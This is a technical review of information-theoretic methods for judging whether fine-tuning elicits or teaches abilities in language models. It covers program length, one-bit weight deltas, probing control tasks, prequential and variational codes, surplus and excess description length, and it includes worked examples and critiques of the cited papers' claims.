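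The definition of task complexity treats format as part of the task, since the scoring rule counts only answers it can parse. With a more lenient rule, Olmo3-32B might start at 50% rather than below 30%, and the same 4,358-bit program would account for less of the final 72.2%. The ability would still look latent, and more so if the model had already been solving the problems.

### One bit per weight

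Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, offered a different kind of evidence that fine-tuning adds little. They took models that other people had fully fine-tuned and compressed the change in each weight to a single bit, which records only whether the weight went up or down:

W_fine ≈ W_base + α · sign(W_fine − W_base)

Here α is a single number for the whole matrix, initially set to the average size of the changes. The researchers then adjusted only these α values to match the compressed model's logits to the fine-tuned model's on 800 short passages of web text.

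| Fine-tuned model | Test | Original | Fine-tuned | One bit per weight | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B Chat | TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 94% |
| Llama 2-7B Chat | GSM8K | 13.6 | 22.7 | 20.2 | 73% |
| Llama 2-13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 36.9 | 44.0 | 43.5 | 93% |
| Llama 2-13B Chat | GSM8K | 22.7 | 33.1 | 31.9 | 88% |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. The compressed models kept most of what fine-tuning had added, although the 7B model lost 2.5 points on GSM8K, more than a quarter of its gain.

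A low-rank approximation of the same update did worse. The signs for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix take 16.8 million bits, the same as two thin matrices of rank 128 at 16 bits per number. But the better of two rank-128 versions reached only 17.8% on GSM8K, and both rank-16 versions scored below the original model. Full fine-tuning had spread the update over many directions, so a low-rank copy lost much of it.

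Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may add little new information, but one bit per weight is still many bits. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the signs would be a hundred times as long as the training data, so most of their length cannot be information from the data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own comparison implies that one bit per weight overstates the information fine-tuning adds, although they write that BitDelta's results "understate" it.

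Their conclusion holds for a dataset the size of GSM8K. But the developers of Olmo3 used about 45 billion tokens in post-training, all the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. At one bit per token, that is 4.5×10¹⁰ bits, about six times the length of an update that stores one bit per parameter of a 7B model. The compressed update would be the shorter description there.

The bits in such an update also differ greatly in importance. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) reports that even slight errors in the average size of the changes, a single statistic, could lower performance. Using several bits per weight worked better than using one.

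The objection to BitDelta also applies to a figure in the program-length experiments. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score after pre-training, 58.4%, took a program of 5×10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program evidently contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A program of about 3×10⁷ bits should be able to produce the same copy by storing the training data and repeating the training, provided the training run is exactly repeatable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained model can need gigabytes of program to reach its best score, but the program is probably that large because it stores the weights instead of the data.

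### Before and after pre-training

The same researchers looked for the origin of these abilities by repeating the search on three versions of a model: with random weights, after pre-training and after post-training. The best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo3-7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pre-training.

The random model is a useful control because it has the same architecture and received the same kinds of intervention. No program in these experiments could make it do school maths, so pre-training must have supplied something essential. But the random model also can't read English, so the comparison cannot separate mathematical ability from the ability to read the question. A model that could read English but not do arithmetic would be a better control.

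On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6% with random weights to 68.5% after pre-training. The score with random weights was presumably as high as 26.6% because almost any text satisfies some of the instructions, such as a ban on a certain word.

Post-training changed the best score much less than the program length needed to reach it. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million for IFEval. For the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this reduction in length as a measure of how much post-training makes an existing ability easier to access.

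They add the caveat that post-training of both models used training data for both tests. SmolLM3's post-training data, for example, included synthetic questions based on the GSM8K training set and instructions modelled on IFEval's rules. The program for a pre-trained model has to supply this information, but a post-trained model already has it in its weights θ, and C(T_δ | θ) counts only the bits in the program. The program would therefore be short whether post-training had elicited the ability or taught it.

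Mid-training also separates the two versions of each model, because the pre-trained checkpoint comes from the end of the first stage of training, before mid-training and post-training. SmolLM3's mid-training used 3.2 trillion tokens, far more than the 37.5 billion in its post-training data. According to *Olmo 3*, 100 billion tokens of mid-training raised the 7B model's average on the maths tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Much of the reduction in program length may therefore have happened before post-training. Measuring the length again at the end of mid-training would separate the effects of mid-training and post-training.

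SmolLM3's scores also fit poorly with the idea that the later training stages only brought out what the model had learned in pre-training. On GSM8K, the best program the researchers found for the pre-trained version scored 58.4%, and the best after the later stages scored 82.8%. Their attempts on the pre-trained version included retraining every weight on the task. Either the later stages taught the model something new, or the researchers missed a better program for the pre-trained version.

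### The missing half of the subtraction

Every program length in these experiments is an upper bound on C(T_δ | θ), because a shorter program may exist. A 4,358-bit program that reaches 72.2% shows that 4,358 bits are enough for that score, given the free libraries. The method can show that a small intervention is enough, but not that a large one is necessary, so the 5 million bits for Olmo3-7B's best score are weak evidence of teaching.

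To calculate I(T_δ; θ), an evaluator also needs C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that performs the task without a pre-trained model. Upper bounds are easy to find here too. The post-trained SmolLM3 scores 82.8% on GSM8K, and its weights compress to about 4×10¹⁰ bits, so a self-contained program of roughly that length can reach this score, though the shortest one could be far smaller. To show that the frozen model holds a lot of information about the task, an evaluator would have to prove that no short self-contained program exists. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate C(T_δ). They therefore define the superficial alignment hypothesis in terms of conditional complexity and presume that tasks such as school maths are complex without a model. This is a reasonable presumption for GSM8K, since decades of work on language processing before large models produced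 no short program that could solve such problems. For an unfamiliar task, an evaluator would have much less evidence.

The same gap limits a use they suggest in AI safety, measuring how much a model's published weights would help with a dangerous task. If I(T_δ; θ) is low, publishing the weights does not make the task much easier. But a developer can show that it is low only by proving that no short program exists for the model, or by finding a self-contained program almost as short as any that uses the weights. Neither is likely to be possible for most dangerous tasks. Finding a short program that works is clear evidence that the published weights make the task accessible with little added information, but a search can fail simply because the developer stopped too soon.

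## Codes that charge for learning a task

Years earlier, researchers met a similar problem when they tried to find out what a frozen model's activations contain. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each word on the way to its output. To look for a property such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that receives only the activations. If the probe labels 97% of words correctly, the activations may contain the property, or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples and used the activations only to recognise each word.

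### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo's activations could not contain these tags, so a probe could learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

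| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise so many random tags could also have memorised many of the real ones.

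Each word must get one random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new text, and every probe would look selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs. A control is useful only if a probe can still use the shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will work when patched into the model. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes still outperform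 it.

Selectivity also depends on the frozen model. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe to memorise random tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model got 74.5% of random tags right. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had found the opposite. The paper concludes that accuracy on a control task cannot simply be credited to the probe. Adapters' capacity for random data also varied with the frozen model, so the same caution applies to them.

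### Charging for the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring code length instead of accuracy. A sender and a receiver both have the activations x, but only the sender has the labels y, which it must transmit to the receiver. The code length includes the bits needed to encode the probe as well as the labels.

Voita and Titov's default probe has about 2 million weights. Storing them at 32 bits each would take 66 million bits, while a plain list of the labels takes about 5.1 million.

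The variational code reduces this cost by sending each weight only as precisely as the task requires. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a distribution α over the weights, and training finds a narrower distribution β whose weights all predict the labels well:

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that a probe with weights θ gives to the correct label. The first term is the number of bits it takes to narrow α down to β, and the second is the average code length of the labels with weights drawn from β. Suppose α spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1. If any value in a range of width 0.25 works equally well, the sender only has to identify one of eight such ranges, which takes 3 bits. If the weight makes no difference, β can equal α and the weight takes 0 bits. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so it removes any precision that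 adds more bits to the first term than it saves in the second.

### An online code worked by hand

In the online code, also called the prequential code, the sender and receiver start with identical untrained probes. The sender transmits the first label, both train their probes on it, and the sender uses the updated probe to encode the second label. They repeat this for the remaining labels, so the sender never transmits the probe's weights.

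Take eight words and a very simple probe that reads one feature of the activations, which puts each word into group A or group B. Before each label, the probe estimates the probability of "noun" as

(nouns so far in this group + 1) / (words so far in this group + 2)

and does the same for "verb". The table shows the code for the real labels and for the same labels in shuffled order.

| Word | Group | Real label | Probability | Bits | Shuffled label | Probability | Bits |
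|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | noun | 1/2 | 1.0 | noun | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | B | verb | 1/2 | 1.0 | verb | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | A | noun | 2/3 | 0.6 | verb | 1/3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | A | noun | 3/4 | 0.4 | verb | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | B | verb | 2/3 | 0.6 | noun | 1/3 | 1.6 |
| 6 | A | noun | 4/5 | 0.3 | noun | 2/5 | 1.3 |
| 7 | B | verb | 3/4 | 0.4 | noun | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | B | verb | 4/5 | 0.3 | verb | 2/5 | 1.3 |
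| Total | | | | 4.6 | | | 9.8 |

When the fourth word arrives, the receiver has already decoded two nouns in group A, so its probe gives "noun" a probability of 3/4, as the sender's does. Both can therefore use the same arithmetic code, and after the eighth label both have the same trained probe. Listing the labels directly would take 8 bits. With this code, the real labels take 4.6 bits, but the shuffled ones take more than 8 because the probe keeps predicting patterns that are not there.

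The code length also depends on the starting probe. If both sides began with a probe that gave every correct label a probability of 0.9, the real labels would take only 1.2 bits. This kind of code is attractive as a test of elicitation because it adds almost no bits for learning when the predictor already has the ability.

With a neural network, the two sides must also share the starting weights, the training procedure and the random seed, so that their copies stay identical. Retraining after every label would be too slow. Voita and Titov instead retrained the probe after 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the labels and so on, roughly doubling each time. If there are K possible labels and retraining happens after t₁, t₂ and so on, the length is

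L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

Here θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. The first block has no trained probe, so the sender transmits it as a plain list.

### Accuracy and code length compared

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with both measures. Layer 0 represents each word without its context, and the layers above it add context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
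|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits. At layer 1 the accuracies differed by less than 6 points, while the code lengths differed by a factor of more than five. Random tags take more bits to learn because no rule can compress them. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words and about 4 bits per tag, for example, the sender would have to convey 160,000 bits in some form, however accurate the probe became.

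The variational code gave similar lengths and also removed units that the probe did not need. The layer 0 probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. At layer 0, the online code was shorter for the real tags in all ten probe designs, at 163–173 kilobits compared with 275–438 for the random tags, even though accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the designs.

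A short code doesn't show that the frozen model has learned anything about grammar. Even layer 0 reduced the code from 5,100 kilobits to 173, because a word's identity largely determines its tag. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. On a larger set of tags, the code was 462 kilobits long with layer 0, 294 with the first random layer and 192 with the first trained layer. So 168 of the 270 kilobits saved came from a layer that had learned nothing and only mixed in information from neighbouring words. Only the remaining 102 kilobits are evidence of what ELMo learned above layer 0.

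### Why neural networks suit prequential codes

Blier and Ollivier had already compared several codes on image classifiers, and the differences were enormous. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) gives these lengths for the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | > 8,600 | > 428,000 |
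| Compressed weights | > 400 | > 14,000 |
| Weights in a random subspace | > 9.3 | > 92.8 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The figures marked ">" cover only the weights, without the labels. The random-subspace figure for MNIST comes from the 290 directions that Li and colleagues needed for LeNet, at 32 bits each. That model reaches about 90% accuracy. The prequential code takes less than half as many bits, includes all 60,000 labels, and leaves the receiver with a network that gets 99.5% of new digits right. (The paper's text gives 24.1 kilobits for the variational code on MNIST, not 22.2, but either figure is more than five times the prequential one.)

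A large network can have a short prequential code because the code's length depends on the network's errors and uncertainty while it learns, not on its size. Ordinary training makes networks generalise well from fairly few examples, and each label they predict confidently takes almost no bits to send. The variational code's poor result surprised Blier and Ollivier, since variational training minimises that code's length. They suspected imperfect optimisation or too simple a family of distributions β, among other possible causes.

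Voita and Titov later found that the two codes agreed to within about 17%, perhaps because they used a newer variational method, so the variational code may be better than it looks in the table. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a refinement in which the sender fits α to the task and transmits it first. But a variational code still requires a special network and a special loss, whereas a prequential code works with ordinary training.

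Code length also has an advantage over training accuracy, which can reach 100% on random labels if the network is large enough. Blier and Ollivier prove that no code is likely to shorten such labels by much. The chance of saving more than 21 bits is below one in a million, however long the list. A prequential code much shorter than the plain list is therefore strong evidence that the labels follow some regularity.

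Blier and Ollivier estimate what a network has learned by subtracting the labels' code length under the final network from their prequential code length. In the hand-worked example, the final probe gives every real label a probability of 5/6, so the eight labels take 2.1 bits. The difference is 2.5 bits, which is roughly the information about the labels that ended up in the probe. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this difference the prequential regret. They prove that its expected value is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, provided that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret also tracked the gap between training and test performance, with correlations above 0.9. However, an adapter with 13 parameters will seldom fit its training labels almost perfectly, so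 the bound will seldom apply to such small interventions.

Prequential codes can be inefficient at the start, because a large network trained on a few examples can be confidently wrong and use more bits than a plain list of the labels. After 1,000 images, one of Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 networks was encoding new labels in fewer bits than a plain list, but it took 5,000 images to make up for the extra bits it had used earlier. An elicitation experiment with a few hundred examples might end before that point, and the code would look long even if the ability was latent. Switching between models helps, because the sender can use a small model early and a large one later.

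### Whether an ability shortens the code

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, used prequential codes to ask which abilities a dataset calls for. They represent an ability as a function f that adds something to each input, such as the answers to simpler questions. The ability helps if the labels have a shorter code when sender and receiver both have f:

L(y | x, f) < L(y | x)

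The sender can sometimes choose among ten models for each block of labels, so that the result depends less on one learning algorithm. Naming the model takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per block, which adds a negligible amount to the total.

Perez and colleagues first checked the method on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated images. Answering "Are there more cubes than spheres?" should be easier for a model that receives the number of each, and the code did get shorter. They then tested the method on HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from two Wikipedia articles. Earlier studies disagreed about whether breaking these questions into simpler ones helped. Perez and colleagues found that it shortened the code, more so for a model with random starting weights than for one with pre-trained weights. The benefit was largest at intermediate levels of performance. With a lot of training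 data, the model could learn the necessary skills without help, so studies that looked only at final performance had understated the benefit.

The method can also compare different kinds of help. In one set of 10,000 sentence pairs, the model had to classify whether one sentence followed from the other or contradicted it. Marking the relevant words shortened the code more than adding a written explanation did.

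If this comparison were applied to a frozen model, the code length would have to include f. Perez and colleagues give f to both sides without including its length in the code, which suits their purpose of studying datasets. But the two counts in the CLEVR example determine the answer without the image, and a function that returned the label would reduce the code to almost nothing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this problem by including the whole intervention in the length of the program.

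### The size of the dataset

A prequential code adds up the cost of every label from the first to the last, so its length reflects performance at all training-set sizes up to n. That is how Perez and colleagues detected a benefit that final performance had hidden. It also means that someone has to choose n, and Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that this choice can reverse the result. They applied the code to ELMo's layers, measuring length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

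| Labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

With 461 labels, layer 0 has the shortest code, and with 474,838 it has by far the longest.

A constructed example from the same paper shows why this happens. Each input is a list of, say, 100 random bits, and the label indicates whether a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. One probe receives the 100 bits. Another receives only a noisy copy of the label that is correct 90% of the time.

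The probe with the noisy copy needs no training, but every label adds 0.47 bits to its code length. The probe with the 100 bits starts by guessing, which adds 1 bit per label. Each label it could not have predicted gives it one more equation about the secret rule, and after 100 such equations it can solve for the rule and predict every later label. Its code length therefore stops growing at 100 bits, the length of the secret. After 100 labels, the code with the noisy copy is much shorter, at 47 bits against nearly 100. The two lengths are equal at about 213 labels, and after 1,000 labels the noisy copy's code has reached 469 bits while the other is still 100.

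An evaluator comparing two frozen models faces the same risk. The model with the shorter code on a small dataset may have a crude version of the ability that never improves, while the other would soon learn the task properly.

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the target instead of the dataset. The researcher chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and adds up only the cost above it. If L(i) is the expected code length of a new label after training on i examples, the surplus description length is

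SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end

If training keeps improving the probe, the terms become zero once the loss falls to ε, and further data do not change the result. On the ELMo task with ε = 0.1 nats, the small dataset gave only lower bounds for all three layers because no probe had reached the target. The large dataset gave 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, while layer 0 still had not reached the target after more than 40,000 nats. The measure shows that the data are insufficient where ordinary code length would have ranked the layers prematurely.

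The ranking now depends on ε. In the example with the secret rule, ε = 0 gives 100 bits for the full input and infinity for the noisy copy, while ε = 0.47 bits gives about 53 bits for the full input and 0 for the noisy copy. This is still an improvement, because the researcher has to state the level of performance at which the two are compared.

But ε cannot be lower than the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the uncertainty that remains about a label when the input is known, because no predictor can achieve a lower loss. If ε is set below that level, every term in the sum stays positive and the total is infinite for every model. Nobody knows H(Y | X) for natural tasks, where some questions have several acceptable answers and some labels are wrong. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the available data and using its loss on held-out examples as ε, since a loss that one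 model has reached must be achievable.

This makes the target reachable in principle, but not necessarily for a frozen model with a small adapter. If the adapter never reaches ε, the surplus is infinite, whether the model lacks the ability or the adapter is too small to bring it out. Excess description length uses the final model's own loss on new labels, so no target has to be chosen in advance.

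## Excess description length as a test for elicitation

Excess description length (EDL) is the prequential code length of the training labels minus the part that training could not remove. Donoway and colleagues define it as

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the code length of the i-th training label just before the model trains on it, n is the number of training labels, and L_test is the final model's average code length for new labels. The difference estimates how much the model learned from the labels that also helps it on new questions.

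An evaluator can get the sum from ordinary training logs and L_test from a held-out test set. The sum covers only the first pass over the data, because the receiver can repeat later passes without another message. Later passes still affect EDL through L_test. EDL rises if they improve the final model, but it falls and can become negative if the model starts to memorise the examples and gets worse on new questions. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average if no training step makes the model worse on new questions on average.

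Take two invented training runs that both start at 3.0 bits per label and end at 0.4:

| Run | Loss before each update (bits) | Sum | n × 0.4 | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 3.0, 3.0, 2.9, 2.7, 2.3, 1.7, 1.1, 0.7 | 17.4 | 3.2 | 14.2 |

Both models improve by 2.6 bits per label, so comparing their scores before and after training doesn't distinguish them. Model A makes most of its progress after one example, as one would expect if it already had the ability. Model B hardly improves over the first three examples, and its EDL is four times Model A's.

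EDL can be zero either because the model had nothing left to learn, as when its loss starts at 0.4 bits and stays there, or because it failed to learn, as when its loss stays at 3.0 bits. EDL is therefore informative only alongside the initial and final losses.

### Sensitivity to the training run

EDL depends on the training algorithm, which is the first limitation Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the evaluator trains model A with too low a learning rate. The losses on the first pass are 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5, and further passes over the same four examples bring the final loss to 0.4. EDL is now 9.0 − 1.6 = 7.4 bits, more than twice as much as before, although the frozen model, the examples and the final loss are the same.

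Donoway and colleagues call this dependence a feature because training methods differ in how efficiently they use data. They advise keeping the method fixed in comparisons. But an evaluator who wants to know what the frozen model contains may mistake a badly tuned run's high EDL for a sign of teaching. She could try several learning rates and keep the lowest EDL among the runs that reach the same final loss. Specifying which of seven learning rates she chose takes 2.8 bits, nearly as much as model A's whole EDL.

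Chance also matters more when EDL is small. Donoway and colleagues show that the standard deviation of EDL grows roughly in proportion to √n. If the code lengths of individual labels vary with a standard deviation of 2 bits, the sum over 100 labels varies by about 20 bits from one random dataset to another. Model A's true EDL would still be 3.4 bits after 100 labels, so an evaluator could not distinguish it from zero with a single run. Adding data makes the problem worse, because the random error grows while the EDL stays the same. The evaluator has to average over many small datasets.

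Long written answers make the variation even larger. *Requential Coding* points out that a prequential code records the exact sequence of training data no matter how much the model learns, so the code becomes very long when the data are unpredictable. EDL subtracts this unpredictability on average, but the random variation in the sum remains. Requential coding instead has a teacher model select training examples from the student model's own output, so the code needs bits only where the two models disagree. This requires a suitable teacher, which the evaluator may not have for the ability in question.

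### Random labels

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to explain what EDL measures. In one of them, the training labels are random.

Suppose 1,000 four-option questions have randomly assigned labels. A model that gives each option a probability of 1/4 needs 2 bits for each label it has not seen, or 2,000 bits for the training set. Even if it then memorises all 1,000 labels, it will still need at least 2,000 bits for 1,000 new ones, so EDL is about zero. The capacity tests in which adapters memorise random tokens measure this memorised information, which EDL leaves out.

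This result assumes that the model starts with nearly equal probabilities, which is not true of a model that can already answer the questions. If the model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, a random label takes about 5 bits on average. Training can reduce this to 2 bits by making the probabilities equal. EDL is then positive, even though the labels contain no pattern. An evaluator who uses shuffled labels as a control should check for this effect, especially if the frozen model already does well on the task.

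### Tasks with many parts

Another toy model represents a task as K separate facts. Each example tests one fact at random, and the model learns a fact the first time it sees it. A label for an unknown fact takes Δ more bits than a label for a known one. After n examples, the expected EDL is

EDL = Δ · [K(1 − qⁿ) − n·qⁿ], where q = 1 − 1/K

The term K(1 − qⁿ) is the expected number of different facts in the training examples, each of which requires Δ extra bits once. A new question has probability qⁿ of testing a fact the model has not seen, so the final model would need Δ · n·qⁿ extra bits for n new questions.

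With few examples, these two terms almost cancel. The description length includes the facts seen in training, but those facts rarely help with a new question because most questions test other facts. As the examples cover more of the facts, what the model has learned lowers the final loss more, and EDL per example rises. It eventually falls again because further examples repeat facts the model has already learned.

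Learning an unfamiliar answer format, by contrast, may take several extra bits on the first label and none after that. Those bits make up a large share of EDL in a small dataset but a negligible one in a large dataset. The table shows EDL per example for 100 facts at 3 bits each, first with no format to learn and then with a format that takes 4 bits and one example to learn.

| Training examples | Facts only | Facts and format |
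|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 4.03 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 180 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

An evaluator who stopped at 20 examples would see EDL per example fall steadily in the last column, even though the model had learned fewer than a fifth of the facts. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand, for instance by including a few solved examples in the prompt.

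An experiment can also easily miss the rise by starting with too many examples. By the paper's formula, EDL per example peaks at about 1.8K examples, or 180 here, when the model has seen 84% of the facts. An experiment that started with 200 examples would show only the decline. The paper, however, associates the rise with K ln K examples, about 460 here, by which time most of the facts have appeared.

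In another toy model, a rule applies to only a few questions. A rule that saves 5 bits per question on 1% of the questions lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits. In a test of dangerous skills, the average over a broad set of questions could therefore hide a large improvement on the few that matter.

### The proposed signatures

Donoway and colleagues propose that elicitation and teaching differ in how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. Under elicitation, it should fall throughout, because each additional label provides less new information than the one before. Under teaching, it may first rise, because the model needs to learn several things before they help much on new questions. They also expect total EDL, relative to the model's improvement, to be small under elicitation and large under teaching.

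The two invented runs show these patterns. Assume each model makes one pass over the data, and its loss on new labels after n examples equals the next loss in its list. For model A, EDL per example falls from 2.0 to 1.4, 1.13 and 0.85 bits as the dataset grows from one to four examples. For model B, it rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.27, 0.6, 1.08, 1.5, 1.69 and 1.78 bits as the dataset grows from one to eight examples, and would fall after that if the loss stayed at 0.4.

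For a single pass, EDL per example is the average loss so far minus the current loss. It rises when learning starts slowly and then speeds up, and falls when the biggest improvement comes first. Whether it rises or falls therefore depends on the shape of the learning curve, and a curve might have either shape for reasons unrelated to elicitation.

In the earlier example of a test on which the longest option is always right, a model could learn the rule from a handful of examples, so EDL per example would soon start to fall even though the rule was new to the model. Conversely, many training runs begin with a very low learning rate and increase it over the first steps. The model barely changes during these steps, so EDL per example can start near zero and then rise, even if the ability is latent.

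EDL also doesn't identify how a model's predictions improved, another limitation that Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. A model that learns to pick the longest option can have the same EDL as one that learns the subject of the test. Both predict new labels better if the correct option also tends to be the longest in the test questions.

The paper also describes EDL per example as an upper bound on how much the loss improves in training. Its own equation implies the opposite for the total improvement:

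L(start) − L(end) = [L(start) − average loss in training] + EDL/n

If training never makes the model worse on average, the term in square brackets is at least zero, so EDL per example is a lower bound on the improvement. For model A, EDL per example is 0.85 bits, while the loss improves by 2.6 bits. A small EDL per example can therefore accompany a large gain, as one would expect from elicitation.

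### Experiments with known and missing skills

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), the empirical companion to the theory, measures EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that, to reach comparable performance, elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching.

The theory paper's preview of these experiments lists Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. TinyStories is a dataset of simple children's stories, so a model trained on it presumably lacks many of the other models' skills. Donoway and colleagues report that all these models showed the expected signatures. EDL per token fell as the dataset grew under elicitation, and at first rose under teaching.

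When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero. Training on shuffled labels can take as much computing as training on real ones, and the model can still memorise them, so EDL evidently responds to regularities in the labels rather than to the amount of training. But shuffling the labels cannot distinguish elicitation from teaching, because the real labels contain a regularity in both cases.

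In a more informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill (multiplication via operator notation, according to the preview) and then measured EDL on a task that required it. Teaching the skill beforehand lowered the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the scaling pattern from that of teaching to that of elicitation.

This result is the strongest evidence for EDL as a test, because the researchers changed the model's prior knowledge themselves. If EDL depended only on task difficulty or answer format, teaching multiplication beforehand should have made much less difference. The size of the effect also makes random variation an unlikely explanation.

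But a model that can multiply may still lack the target ability. It might need to learn when the task calls for multiplication, and its EDL would then be lower because it had less to learn. The experiment shows that prior knowledge of a component shortens the code. It is weaker evidence that a short code means the model already had the whole ability. The reduction was by a factor of 10 in one case and 100 in another, which suggests that prior ability is a matter of degree.

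The measurement also excludes the bits needed for the pre-teaching, just as program length excludes whatever post-training has already put into the weights. A low EDL therefore describes a particular checkpoint and is weak evidence of how hard the ability was to produce.

### How much one label can tell a model

In the theory paper, Donoway and colleagues explain elicitation from a single example by arguing that one yes-or-no label can supply many bits. They imagine a learner choosing among m possible rules. If a label rules out all but one of them, the learner's uncertainty falls by log₂ m bits, even though a yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most 1 bit.

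This can happen, but only rarely. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the label turns out to be "yes", it identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits. That happens once in 1,024 times. Otherwise the label is "no", which eliminates a single rule and supplies about 0.0014 bits. The average is

(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

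A question on which half the rules answer "yes" is far more useful. Either label then eliminates 512 rules and supplies exactly 1 bit. No yes-or-no question can supply more than that on average, because the expected information that a label Y gives about a rule h is never greater than the entropy of the label:

I(Y; h) ≤ H(Y)

The paper's section on this point incorrectly states that I(Y; h) can reach log₂ m even when H(Y) is small. I(Y; h) is an average over all possible labels, and only the information from one particular outcome, such as the rare "yes", can be that large.

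Proposition 5.2 in the same paper is stated more cautiously, but its assumptions make it nearly trivial. It assumes that only one rule predicts the observed label, and that the m rules are divided equally among the k possible labels, so m/k rules predict each label. Both assumptions can hold only if m = k. With yes-or-no labels, there are then only two rules, and choosing between them takes 1 bit.

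Under the proposition's assumptions, the log₂ k bits that the example adds to EDL equal the log₂ m bits by which it improves generalisation, although the conclusion is worded as if the second number could be much larger. The proposition then drops the equal division and limits a single example's contribution to the smaller of log₂ k and log₂ m. This limit holds only for the average over possible labels, and only if the learner's probabilities are accurate. The rare "yes" exceeds it, adding 10 bits to EDL when log₂ k is 1.

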